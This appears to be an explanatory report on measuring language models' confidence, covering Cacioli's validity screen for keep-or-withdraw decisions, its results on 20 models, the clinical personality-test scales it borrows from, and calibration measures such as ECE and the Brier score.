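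The trained model's confidence still tracked difficulty poorly. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. First training the model on examples spread evenly over the confidence scale improved both ECE and AUROC. An evaluator testing a finished model can't add this training, and so has to treat high stated confidence as partly the model's default.

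### What to fix and report

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for comparing stated and token confidence. The right-hand column gives their evidence for each item.

| Choice | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that produced the answer | Full prompt and sampling settings | Token confidence was 0.187 higher for an answer produced under the same prompt than for one from another prompt |
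| Answer scored | That token confidence and the grade concern the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead moved the ECE gap by up to 0.224 |
| Text before the answer | Full text, including chat formatting, and where the answer starts | Moved the gap by 0.287 (ECE) and 0.189 (AUROC) |
| Combining token probabilities | Mean over the answer, first token or another rule | Moved the ECE gap by about 0.05 |
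| Grading | Grading rule and answer format | Exact matching moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after a bare question |
| Measures | AUROC or another ranking measure beside ECE | After a bare question, average ECE favoured token confidence and average AUROC favoured stated confidence |
| ECE calculation | Method and grouping | Moved the gap by up to 0.027 on average |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the gap between the signals | 5 of 13 apparent AUROC flips were not clear of noise |
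| Supplied answers | Source and exact wording | Two correct forms differed by 0.114 |

For stated confidence, the checklist should also cover how the evaluator asked for it, the endpoints of the scale and their labels, any payoffs, and whether the confidence came in the same reply as the answer. Evaluators should include a one-line count of how often each confidence value occurs, so that readers can see any clustering. If the model made a binary choice to answer or decline, the report should give the share of answers kept and, if possible, the model's best guess for each question it declined.

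Two models' scores are comparable only if all these choices are the same for both. Even then, a prompt that works for one model can fail for another, as the "I don't know" prompt failed with Llama-3-8B. A general ranking should therefore use more than one way of asking for confidence, and the validity screen needs to be repeated for each.

Token confidence depends on the text that precedes it, and no choice of text is neutral. Kim and Kang suggest choosing the text to match how the confidence will be used. If a system will use token confidence to decide whether to give its own answer, the evaluator should measure it under the prompt that produces the answer. Recalibration doesn't transfer reliably between texts. When Kim and Kang fitted a recalibration under one text and applied it under the other, the Brier score was worse in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.05 to 0.15 depending on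 the method and direction. A threshold for abstaining or routing should therefore be set using the finished system's prompt.

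## Does the stated confidence carry any information about correctness?

An evaluator with clean data and a fixed prompt can test whether a model's confidence is related to correctness at all. The November 2026 version of Cacioli's paper gives the current rules for his validity screen and comes with a program that applies them.

### The table and its rates

For each answer, the screen needs a grade and a confidence that is either high or low. A choice to keep or withdraw an answer already has this form. For numbers from 0 to 100, the evaluator picks a cut point, and any confidence at or above it counts as high. The evaluator leaves out declined questions and any values that the software filled in, then counts the remaining answers in a two-by-two table. In this invented example, a model gets 160 of 200 questions right:

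| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (kept) | 152 | 36 |
| Low confidence (withdrawn) | 8 | 4 |

The screen calculates three rates from the table. Their abbreviations come from clinical personality tests.

- L is the share of errors with high confidence: 36 of 40, or 0.90.
- Fp is the share of correct answers with low confidence: 8 of 160, or 0.05.
- RBS, or the contrast, is Fp minus the share of errors with low confidence: 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. It is negative when a model withdraws its errors more often than its correct answers, as it should, and positive when confidence points the wrong way.

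None of these statistics is new, as Cacioli acknowledges. The contrast is Youden's J with the sign reversed. Youden's J is a common measure of how well a medical test separates sick people from healthy ones. When confidence has only two levels, the contrast also determines the AUROC, which is (1 − contrast) / 2, or 0.525 here. Counting pairs gives the same result. Among the 6,400 possible pairs of a correct answer and an error, the correct answer has higher confidence in 608, lower confidence in 288 and the same confidence in 5,504, and each tie counts as half. The correlation between high confidence and correctness is about 0.08.

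The model withdrew only four of its errors, so chance could easily have produced a contrast this small. The screen therefore puts a 95% interval around each rate. For L and Fp it uses Wilson intervals, which suit proportions close to 0 or 1, as *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* notes. In the example, the interval for Fp runs from 0.026 to 0.096, and the interval for the share of errors withdrawn runs from 0.040 to 0.231. The screen combines the two to get the limits of the contrast:

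lower limit = −0.05 − √[(0.05 − 0.026)² + (0.231 − 0.10)²] = −0.18

upper limit = −0.05 + √[(0.096 − 0.05)² + (0.10 − 0.040)²] = +0.03

Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, tested this way of combining intervals on simulated medical tests. With 20 people in each group, the interval contained the true value in 91.5% to 99.7% of samples, depending on the setting. A bootstrap interval, which is computed by resampling the data, contained it in at most 93.9% of samples, and in some settings in none. The simulated tests separated the two groups far better than most models' confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so the comparison supports the method but doesn't show how accurate it is for weak signals.

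### From rates to a verdict

The screen applies four rules:

1. If Fp is 0.50 or more, the model withdraws at least half of its correct answers. The verdict is Invalid if the lower limit for Fp is above 0.40, and Indeterminate if it isn't.
2. If L is 0.95 or more, the model keeps at least 19 of every 20 errors. The verdict is Invalid if the lower limit for L is above 0.90, and Indeterminate if it isn't.
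3. If the contrast is above zero, the verdict is Invalid if its whole interval is above zero, and Indeterminate if it isn't.
4. If none of the first three rules applies, the verdict is Valid if the whole interval for the contrast is below zero, and Indeterminate if it isn't.

A single Invalid result overrides all other results. The screen calculates a rate only when its denominator has at least ten answers. If a model makes fewer than ten errors, the contrast can't be calculated, and the verdict is Uncertifiable unless Fp has already triggered a flag. The screen also gives a warning when 95% or more of the confidences fall on one side, but this doesn't affect the verdict, because an accurate model that rarely withdraws an answer will also set off the warning.

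The model in the example passes the first three rules, but the interval for its contrast includes zero, so the verdict is Indeterminate. With the same percentages on 800 questions, the interval would run from about −0.11 to −0.01 and the verdict would be Valid. But the confidence would be no more useful, because its AUROC would still be 0.525 and discarding the low-confidence answers would still raise accuracy only from 80% to 80.9%. A Valid verdict means that the data show some link between confidence and correctness, even if the link is weak.

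An Invalid verdict is also slightly weaker than the thresholds suggest, because the limits in the first two rules are set below the thresholds. An Invalid verdict based on L is good evidence that a model keeps more than 90% of its errors, but not that it keeps 95%.

Even so, the screen needs many errors to establish that a model is confident about everything. If a model keeps all of its n errors, the lower Wilson limit for L is n / (n + 3.84), which is above 0.90 only when n is at least 35. If it keeps 97% of them, the minimum is 71 errors, and at 95% it is 139. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly would make 35 errors in about 700 questions and 139 in about 2,780. Evaluators should therefore choose a test's size based on the number of errors they expect.

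### How the screen treats known patterns

Cacioli simulated eleven ways of responding, each with a fixed chance of keeping a correct answer and a fixed chance of keeping a wrong one. Each simulated test had 500 questions and either 40 or 150 errors, and he ran each version 2,000 times. The table shows seven of the eleven.

| Pattern | Correct answers kept | Errors kept | Valid / Indeterminate / Invalid, 40 errors | Valid / Indeterminate / Invalid, 150 errors |
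|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100% | 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
| Keeps almost everything | 97% | 97% | 4 / 66 / 30% | 3 / 6 / 91% |
| Random, keeps 95% | 95% | 95% | 4 / 84 / 12% | 3 / 46 / 51% |
| Random, keeps 80% | 80% | 80% | 3 / 95 / 2% | 2 / 95 / 3% |
| Random, keeps half | 50% | 50% | 2 / 46 / 51% | 3 / 45 / 52% |
| Weakly informative | 90% | 75% | 77 / 23 / 0% | 99 / 1 / 0% |
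| Weakly inverted | 85% | 95% | 0 / 60 / 40% | 0 / 8 / 92% |

Random responses were classified as Valid in only 2% to 4% of runs, about the rate expected with a 95% interval. The rate is this low because of the fourth rule, which Cacioli added in the latest version. Before that, a model that kept a random 80% of its answers was classified as Valid about half the time.

The screen is less consistent in whether it classifies an uninformative signal as Invalid or Indeterminate. A model that keeps a random half of its answers has an Fp close to 0.50, so it falls on either side of the first threshold by chance. The weakly informative pattern is a more serious problem for anyone who treats Indeterminate as a failure. Its confidence helps identify errors, but with 40 errors the screen failed to detect this in 23% of runs.

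### Results for 20 models

Cacioli then applied the screen to the keep-or-withdraw decisions from *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 20 models. He used only the 452 two-option questions, which he had based on experiments in learning, attention, social reasoning and other areas of psychology. One asks whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. Each model answered each question once, in a separate conversation.

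Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate and one was Invalid. The table shows the five that were not Valid and three that were.

| Model | Errors | L | Fp | Correlation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | too few errors | 0.946 | 0.03 | Invalid |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 0.958 | 0.040 | 0.00 | Indeterminate |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 27 | 0.963 | 0.007 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
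| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0.909 | 0.028 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 87 | 0.517 | 0.378 | 0.08 | Indeterminate |
| Gemma 3 1B | 138 | 0.594 | 0.299 | 0.10 | Valid |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.31 | Valid |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 0.404 | 0.193 | 0.29 | Valid |

R1 was Invalid only because of its Fp. It also withdrew all six of its errors, but a model that withdrew 95% of its answers at random would withdraw all six about 70% of the time. The data therefore can't show whether R1's withdrawals are related to correctness.

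Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 errors, and Qwen3 Thinking kept 26 of its 27. Both appear to keep everything, but establishing this with the screen requires at least 35 errors, and half of the 20 models, including these two, made fewer.

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano failed only the fourth rule, and only narrowly, with upper limits of +0.006 and +0.009 on their contrasts. GPT-5.4 nano's contrast (−0.105) was almost the same as Gemma 3 1B's (−0.106), but Gemma made 138 errors, enough to give a narrower interval and a Valid verdict. The two verdicts differ more because of the amount of evidence than because of the quality of the confidence.

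The Valid models also differ a good deal in how useful their confidence is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar correlations, but Gemini withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong, and kept its other 27 errors. Haiku withdrew 60% of its errors, along with 19% of its correct answers.

The overall share of answers a model keeps would be a misleading measure here. In his April 2026 paper on the battery, which he has not yet corrected, Cacioli classed Gemini 2.5 Pro as having blanket confidence because it kept at least 95% of its answers. But the model was right 93% of the time, so it should have kept most of them. L and Fp avoid this problem because they treat errors and correct answers separately.

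L still depends on which questions produce the errors. The battery includes six deliberately misleading questions about learning, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong while keeping and betting on every answer. GLM-5, one of those 17, kept 16 of its 20 wrong answers, which gives an L of 0.80. Without the six questions, its L would be 0.71.

### How stable the verdicts are

Cacioli tested how much the verdicts depend on the particular questions by screening 1,000 random halves of each model's answers. Only 6 of the 20 models kept their full-set verdict in at least 90% of the halves. Gemma 3 1B kept its verdict least often, in 27% of halves, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 at 49%.

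This is a demanding test, because halving the questions also halves the number of errors. A verdict that changes on half the data may still be reasonably secure on all of it, but no one has run the battery a second time to check. Gemma 3 1B's verdict also changed, to Indeterminate, when Cacioli added the free-text questions he had excluded because of grading errors. The same addition changed GPT-5.4 nano's verdict to Valid. No verdict changed when he moved the threshold for L anywhere between 0.93 and 0.97.

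### What the screen adds to a significance test

An evaluator could skip the screen and test only whether confidence correlates positively with correctness. In the battery, this would select the same five models, because the fourth rule also tests that relationship.

Unlike that test, the screen separates reasons for failure that call for different responses. R1 withdraws almost everything, so an evaluator could try another way of asking or decide not to use the signal. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Thinking appear to keep almost everything, and collecting more of their errors would show whether they do. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano show no fixed pattern and no detectable link to correctness.

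However, only R1's reason is firmly established. For two of the other models, the screen suggests a possible reason but doesn't confirm it, and for the last two it shows none. The two-by-two table would also provide most of the benefit. If evaluators reported its four counts and an interval for the contrast, readers could see these patterns without any verdicts.

The screen also doesn't show why a model keeps or withdraws its answers. Qwen3 Thinking kept 96% of its wrong answers, while the version without a reasoning mode kept 73%. R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, while DeepSeek V3.2, a related model without R1's reasoning training, withdrew 7%. If reasoning affects these choices, it doesn't always affect them in the same direction, and two pairs of models are too few to conclude more.

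### Where to cut a 0–100 scale

When a model states its confidence as a number, the verdict can depend entirely on the cut point. Suppose a model gives 98 for every correct answer and 92 for each of its 50 errors, so its AUROC is 1. With a cut point of 50, every error counts as high confidence, so L is 1 and the verdict is Invalid. At 95, the verdict is Valid. At 100, every correct answer counts as low confidence, so the verdict is Invalid.

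Real models come close to this pattern because they mostly state high confidence. In Cacioli's atlas of 33 models, the typical model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. He screened three sets of data: the atlas, the 20 battery models' responses to a second set of 500 MMLU questions, and data that Yang, Tsai and Yamada released in 2024 for 11 models on ten question sets.

| Data | Cut point of 50 | Cut points of 90 to 95 |
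|---|---|---|
| Atlas (33 models) | 24 Invalid | 28 to 29 Valid |
| Second MMLU set (20 models) | 9 Invalid, 7 Indeterminate | 14 to 15 Valid |
| Yang and colleagues (110 combinations of model and question set) | 94 Invalid | About half Valid |

The results at a threshold of 50 are accurate for a system that withholds answers with stated confidence below 50, which would withhold almost nothing, including almost none of the errors. These results don't show that stated confidence is uninformative, since the average AUROC in the atlas was 0.697 and the highest was 0.806.

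An interval for the AUROC of the original numbers tests more directly whether they carry information. Gemma 3 4B was not Valid at any of the six cut points that Cacioli tried, but its AUROC of 0.528 had an interval from 0.502 to 0.553, which suggests a real though very weak link between confidence and correctness. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95 even though its AUROC was 0.505 and its interval included the chance level of 0.5. Trying several cut points makes it more likely that an uninformative signal will pass at one of them.

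Cacioli therefore recommends choosing one cut point in advance, preferably the threshold that the finished system will use. He advises against splitting each model's confidences at their median, because so many are tied at a few values that the treatment of ties can decide the result. In the atlas, 31 models were classed as Valid when ties at the median counted as high, but 28 were classed as Invalid when they counted as low.

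The cut point also affects how often a verdict stays the same on new questions. For the 20 models that answered both sets of MMLU questions, the verdicts from the two sets agreed 65% of the time with a cut point of 50, 80% with 90 and 90% with 95. At 50, a model has so few low confidences that the verdict depends on which questions happen to receive them. The AUROCs of the original confidence numbers were strongly correlated between the two sets (0.88).

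### A preregistered study of small models

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli put 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He registered his predictions and screening rules before collecting the data. He expected at least four of the models to be classed as Invalid under those rules, and all seven were. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95 or more in 91.7% of the replies that the software could parse.

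The study used the April 2026 rules, which differ from the current ones. They set the cut point at 50. A signal was automatically Invalid if it had fewer than three distinct values or if more than 95% of the confidences fell on the same side of the cut point. If any cell of the table held fewer than five answers, the verdict was "Insufficient". A Valid verdict required no evidence that confidence was linked to correctness. The paper also defended the screen with a comparison between Valid and Invalid models, which Cacioli has since withdrawn as nearly circular.

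Most of the seven verdicts would probably stay the same under the current rules with the same cut point. Two models never gave a confidence below 50, and the others gave 50 or more on between 94.9% and 98.6% of their errors. The models got 59% to 76% of the questions right, so most of them made enough errors to establish blanket confidence. But one model's L of 0.949 is just below the current threshold, so its verdict would depend on its contrast.

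A higher cut point could change more of them. The AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, so confidence was weakly related to correctness even though every model was classified as Invalid. The paper argues that this weak relationship comes from the small share of replies below the ceiling, and that a system can't act on a signal that is the same for 97% of inputs. This is a good reason not to use these confidences to decide when to abstain, but it doesn't rule out using the few lower ones to flag answers for checking.

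The seven verdicts were also much more stable than those in the battery. Each was the same on both random halves of the questions. These models made more errors, and at a cut point of 50 most were far from a Valid verdict.

Cacioli also tested whether words would work better than numbers, using a scale of ten phrases. With this prompt, the accuracy of five of the models fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%, which made the comparison impossible. The prompt's wording may have caused this, because it told the models to classify how likely "the answer above" was to be correct when they had not yet answered, and it did not ask them to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses nearly the same wording, but shows the model its earlier answer first.

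### Whether a verdict carries over to another format

A model can pass the screen when asked about its confidence in one way and fail when asked in another. In the battery, which had models choose whether to keep their answers, R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Thinking were not Valid. But when Cacioli asked them in the atlas to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, all three were Valid at a cut point of 90, with AUROCs of 0.769, 0.765 and 0.745. Three Gemma 3 models were Valid in the battery but Invalid in the atlas at the same cut point, with AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565.

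Across the 20 models in both data sets, the rank correlation between the battery correlation and the atlas AUROC was −0.07, or +0.07 with the second set of MMLU questions. The battery results were therefore not a useful guide to how well a model's numerical confidence would separate correct from incorrect answers on MMLU.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the format, because the battery and MMLU also ask different questions, and MMLU questions have four options instead of two. Noise in the battery results would also weaken any correlation. With only 20 models, a rough 95% interval around −0.07 runs from about −0.5 to +0.4, so a moderate correlation is still possible.

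Comparing formats on the same questions gives better evidence that the format matters. In the battery, R1 bet that it was right on five of the six errors it withdrew, but on only 39% of its correct answers. It withdrew 37% of its correct answers and then bet that they were right. Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence depended on the format of the request, and they advise against routing questions on stated confidence alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in how researchers obtain confidence may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

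A model's decisions about whether to answer might also reflect its chances of being right better than its stated confidence does. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raises this possibility for models whose decisions don't follow their stated confidence. An evaluator could test it by collecting both for the same answers and comparing each with the grades. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* collects both and repeats the decision with a prompt that omits cautionary language. Comparing the two decisions can help show whether a model withholds answers because of its own uncertainty or because of the cautionary language.

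## What does research on people say about screening responses first?

Cacioli took the names of his screen's indices, and the principle of checking responses before interpreting them, from clinical personality testing. But the data he screens look more like those from experiments on human confidence. In a personality test, people describe themselves, and there is no answer key. Metacognition researchers, like evaluators of language models, set tasks with known answers and ask how confident the respondent is in each answer. Practitioners in both fields discard some responses before the main analysis, but for different reasons.

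### Validity scales in personality tests

Cacioli draws on the MMPI-3 (the third version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory) and the PAI (Personality Assessment Inventory). People mark each MMPI-3 statement true or false, and rate the PAI's 344 statements on a four-point scale. Clinicians use the results to look for problems such as depression and paranoia, sometimes for courts or employers. Someone who answers at random, or who exaggerates to win a disability claim, still gets a score for every problem. Both tests therefore include validity scales, which check the responses for signs of such answering.

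The MMPI-3's VRIN scale detects random answers by comparing responses to pairs of related statements. Someone who marks "I sleep well" true and "I usually get a good night's sleep" false (invented examples) has contradicted themselves, and many contradictions suggest that the person wasn't reading. The TRIN scale uses pairs with opposite meanings, such as "I sleep well" and "I lie awake most nights", to detect people who mostly answer "true", or mostly "false", whatever the statement. The PAI has an inconsistency scale (ICN) and an infrequency scale (INF), which contains statements that nearly everyone answers the same way, whatever their mental health.

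Over-reporting scales count rare complaints. According to *Clinical Consultation in the Workplace*, the F scale of the MMPI-2-RF, the MMPI-3's predecessor, counts answers that are unusual in the general population, Fp those unusual among psychiatric patients, and Fs those unusual among medical patients. A seriously ill person may give many answers that are rare in the general population, but should give few that are rare among other patients. The FBS and RBS scales cover bodily, cognitive and memory complaints that often go with exaggeration. For under-reporting, L detects denial of common faults, and K detects claims of unrealistically good adjustment. The PAI has one scale for negative impressions (NIM) and one for positive impressions (PIM).

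Pearson's *MMPI-3 Interpretation Worksheet* (2019) places the validity scales before all the others. Ohio University's *MMPI-3 Interpretive Worksheet* also has clinicians rule out inconsistency before interpreting signs of over- or under-reporting. This order makes sense because someone who answers blindly will pick some answers that hardly anyone else gives, and so will seem to exaggerate. If the responses are invalid, the clinician does not interpret the other scales. But most warnings affect only part of the test. Clinicians should be cautious about bodily complaints when Fs is high, and about low scores when L or K is high, since someone who plays down their problems may have more of them than the scores suggest.

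### Published exclusion rules

Most validity scales use T-scores, which set the average of a reference group at 50 and one standard deviation at ten points. The table compares the limits in three studies. *Personality and Psychopathology in Adults with Noonan Syndrome* tested people with a genetic disorder. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* (Uttl, Sikma and Tat, 2025) tested Canadian students. *Clinical Trajectories in Adolescents with and without a History of Non-Suicidal Self-Injury* used a version of the PAI for adolescents.

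| Sign of a problem | Noonan study (MMPI-2-RF) | Student study (PAI) | Self-injury study (adolescent PAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered statements | 15 or more | More than 17 | – |
| Inconsistent answers | VRIN above 80 | ICN 73 or more | ICN 78 or more |
| Mostly "true" or mostly "false" | TRIN above 80 | – | – |
| Inattentive answers | – | INF 75 or more | INF 79 or more |
| Over-reporting | F above 120; Fp, Fs or FBS above 100 | – | NIM 85 or more |
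| Under-reporting | L above 80; K above 70 | – | PIM 72 or more |

The Noonan study applied its limits for inconsistency strictly and excluded one of 19 patients. It treated the limits for over- and under-reporting as a matter of judgement. One patient had an Fs score above 100, but the researchers kept the results because the disorder could explain the unusual bodily complaints. *Differentiating Functional Cognitive Disorder from Early Neurodegeneration* took a similar approach with patients at a clinic. It excluded the personality results of patients who gave random or fixed answers, but not those of patients with high over-reporting scores, because many physical symptoms can also raise those scores. Only an extreme F score would have led to exclusion for over-reporting, and no patient had one.

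### Careless answers and flat confidence

Survey researchers screen for people who click through a questionnaire without reading it. The signs include implausibly fast completion, long runs of the same answer, and failure to follow a planted instruction such as "choose 'slightly true' here". Some researchers also borrow items from the clinical tests. *Examining Schizotypal Personality Scales Within and Across Interpersonal Circumplex Surfaces* used eight infrequency items from the PAI to check for inattention and carelessness. Researchers can use these checks without a theory about why someone might want to look ill or well.

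Metacognition researchers also exclude people who paid full attention but whose data can't support the measurement. They commonly leave out participants who gave nearly the same confidence on every trial, or whose accuracy was close to chance or close to perfect, though the exact limits vary between laboratories. Constant ratings give an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the person knows. A participant who gets 196 of 200 trials right makes only four errors, and each accounts for a quarter of the comparisons between correct answers and errors, so a single slip of the finger on an easy trial could lower the AUROC by as much as 0.25. Accuracy near chance brings the problem of lucky guesses that Fleming and Lau describe.

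These rules screen people on accuracy and the spread of their confidence, not on whether confidence tracks correctness. Dropping everyone with a low AUROC would automatically raise the average AUROC. Cacioli's fourth rule, however, requires confidence to track correctness, so averaging AUROC over only the Valid models would overstate how well models discriminate.

Exclusion also means something different when an evaluator wants to know whether to rely on a particular model. An experimenter who studies people in general can drop one participant and use the rest, but the evaluator can't replace the model with another. If the model says 95% on every question, the evaluator should report that.

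### Does screening improve prediction?

Psychologists disagree about whether validity scales, which measure response bias, make the rest of a test more accurate. McGrath, Mitchell and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for response bias as a source of error variance*, looked for evidence that they do. A personality score should predict something outside the test, such as job performance. If a validity scale works, either correcting people's scores for bias should make that prediction more accurate, or the prediction should be less accurate for the people the scale flags, so that a psychologist knows whose scores to distrust.

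McGrath and colleagues found only 41 studies, out of about 4,000 candidates, that tested this in applied settings. There were enough studies of general personality assessment and the workplace to conclude that support was weak, but too few on emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic cases to draw a conclusion. *Response bias* (2010), a blog post about the review, notes that none of the studies tested the scales in real custody or criminal proceedings. The review found signs that random or careless answers distort results, but only in a small set of studies.

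One possible explanation is that exaggeration is rarer than clinicians think. Suppose 5 people in 100 exaggerate, and a scale flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will flag four people who exaggerate and nine or ten who don't. Wrong flags can also affect some groups more than others. According to the blog post, screening job applicants for overly positive answers has removed a disproportionate number of otherwise qualified minority candidates.

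Erard (2012) describes the replies to the review in *Introduction to Assessment Special Section on Validity Scales in Personality Testing*. Rohling and colleagues argued in 2011 that the review had missed at least five studies in which bias scales did identify less predictive scores. They also objected that it had applied evidence about people who make themselves look good to people who make themselves look ill. Only two of the studies in the review directly tested scales for exaggerated emotional distress.

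Leslie Morey, who developed the PAI, argued that the review's criteria for studies and evidence were so narrow that it was very unlikely to find support for validity scales. He reanalysed its one forensic study, on misconduct among prisoners, and concluded that the study did support them. In *Response bias in assessment of psychopathology*, he adds that even the kind of field study McGrath and colleagues preferred shows the predicted effect. Morey has an obvious interest in the result, as does Yossef Ben-Porath, who co-wrote both the MMPI-3 and the reply by Rohling and colleagues. That is no reason to dismiss their arguments, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

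Erard also describes a very large study of disability claimants, about a quarter of whom scored above the recommended limits on several over-reporting scales. These high scorers' clinical scores agreed less well with other measures of the same problems. This is the effect McGrath and colleagues had asked to see, but the other measures were also self-reports, so the study doesn't show that screening improves predictions of what people do. In another study, PAI validity scales picked out people who had been asked to fake post-traumatic stress disorder. This is evidence that the scales can detect faking, but it doesn't show that using them improves predictions.

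Removing random or careless answers is therefore less controversial than correcting exaggeration, though both have less applied evidence behind them than the routine use of validity scales suggests. A comparable test for language models would check whether a model's screening verdict on one set of questions helps predict how well its confidence works on another, beyond what its AUROC on the first set predicts. The comparison that Cacioli has withdrawn could not show this, because it used the same answers for the verdicts and for the performance they were meant to predict.

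### What carries over to language models

Cacioli bases the analogy on the structure of the data. In both cases, a respondent gives fixed-format responses to a series of items, and a general habit may hide any information about the individual items. But a model's data also include grades, so an evaluator can compare confidence with correctness directly. A clinician doesn't know whether someone really lies awake at night, and has to infer exaggeration from contradictions and rare answers.

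The borrowed names make this difference easy to miss. The L scale on the MMPI-3 identifies people who deny common faults, while L in the model screen is the share of errors with high confidence. RBS on the MMPI-3 concerns exaggerated memory complaints, but in the model screen it is a comparison of two withdrawal rates. Neither model index can be calculated without an answer key.

The clinical tests helped Cacioli find a gap in his own method. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a companion paper that he has since replaced, he counted it as a success that the screen passed a simulated model which kept a random 80% of its answers. In the corrected paper, he notes that clinicians check for random answers as well as over- and under-reporting before they accept a set of responses. His fourth rule now checks for random answers too. Copying the clinical method more literally would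 work less well. A model that gives 95% confidence every time would pass any test for contradictions between reworded questions, although its confidence carries no information.

Some of the original evidence for the analogy also no longer holds. The companion paper reported that two dimensions explained 94.6% of the variation in six indices, and compared those dimensions to over-reporting and under-reporting in people. Cacioli has removed this analysis because one of the six indices, the contrast, equals Fp + L − 1, where Fp and L are two of the others, so the six were not independent measurements. Two indices that the paper presented as unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10, have a correlation of −0.65 in the corrected data.

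Personality tests also depend on norms, which can become outdated. Uttl and colleagues scored 204 students in 2024 and 2025 against American norms from 1990. A quarter scored 70 or more on the negative-impression scale of the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), compared with about 2% expected under a normal distribution. Only 1% scored that high on inconsistency and 2% on infrequency. Outdated norms can therefore make ordinary respondents seem to be exaggerating, even when they show little sign of careless answering.

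Language models have no comparable reference population. The 20 models in Cacioli's battery come from only seven families, and companies replace their models quickly. The companion paper flagged models that stood out from the rest of the sample, but the current screen uses fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds don't go out of date in the same way, though Cacioli did not derive them from the harm of acting on a wrong answer. He also recommends comparing models within a family, since all four Gemini models in the battery had a high L, from 0.864 to 0.958.

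Motives are harder to transfer from people to models. A clinician who suspects exaggeration is assessing a person with real symptoms, whose account may differ from what they experience. In the companion paper, Cacioli considers the objection that a model's choice to keep an answer is a trained policy and doesn't report on anything. Cacioli replies that a random number generator that kept 95% of its answers would deserve the same flag, because the screen only tests whether the signal carries information. This defends the statistics well, but it means that an Invalid verdict is no reason to think the model has a more accurate estimate that it isn't stating. The corrected paper accepts that motives don't transfer.

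A clinician also assumes that the person who took the test will be much the same next week, which holds better for some validity scales than for others. In the American data that Uttl and colleagues reproduce, the correlation between two sittings was 0.80 for negative impressions but only 0.32 for inconsistency, perhaps partly because so few people answer inconsistently. With models, changing the prompt can change the verdict. Cacioli screened data that Yang and colleagues had collected with 17 prompting methods. With a cut point of 90, between 19% and 60% of the combinations of model and question set were Invalid, depending on the method. Some patterns do persist across topics. With the basic prompt, one small model, Qwen1.5-7B, was Invalid on all ten question sets.

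It is easier for an evaluator than for a clinician to check which verdicts stay the same on a retest, because people get tired and remember their earlier answers. A model can take the whole test again in fresh conversations, with the same prompt or a different one.

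## What do the overall calibration measures capture?

A validity screen can show that a model's confidence is related to correctness, but not how strong the relationship is or whether answers given 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Evaluators use the overall measures to assess both, and the measures can disagree. For example, suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A states 80% confidence every time. Model B states 95% on its correct answers and 60% on its errors.

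| Measure | Model A | Model B | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.074 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate among the 80 most confident answers | 20% | 0% | 0% |

ECE favours A, and the other three favour B.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Larger bins count for more:

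ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. B gives 80 answers 95% confidence, and all are correct (a gap of 0.05). It gives the other 20 answers 60% confidence, and all are wrong (a gap of 0.60). Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

The vertical bars make every gap positive, so overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. Without them, the result is average confidence minus accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) reports this difference separately because its sign shows the direction of the error. For B, the difference is 0.88 − 0.80 = +0.08, since B's underconfidence on correct answers offsets part of its overconfidence on errors.

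Gaps can still cancel inside a bin, so merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it. With only two bins, split at 50%, all of B's answers would fall in the upper bin, and B's ECE would be 0.08 instead of 0.16.

### The Brier score and its three parts

As a formula, the Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)². For A it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074. If an evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

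Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy. It is high when different confidences go with very different accuracies.
- Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy). It doesn't depend on the confidences at all.

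| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model B | 0.074 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.074 |

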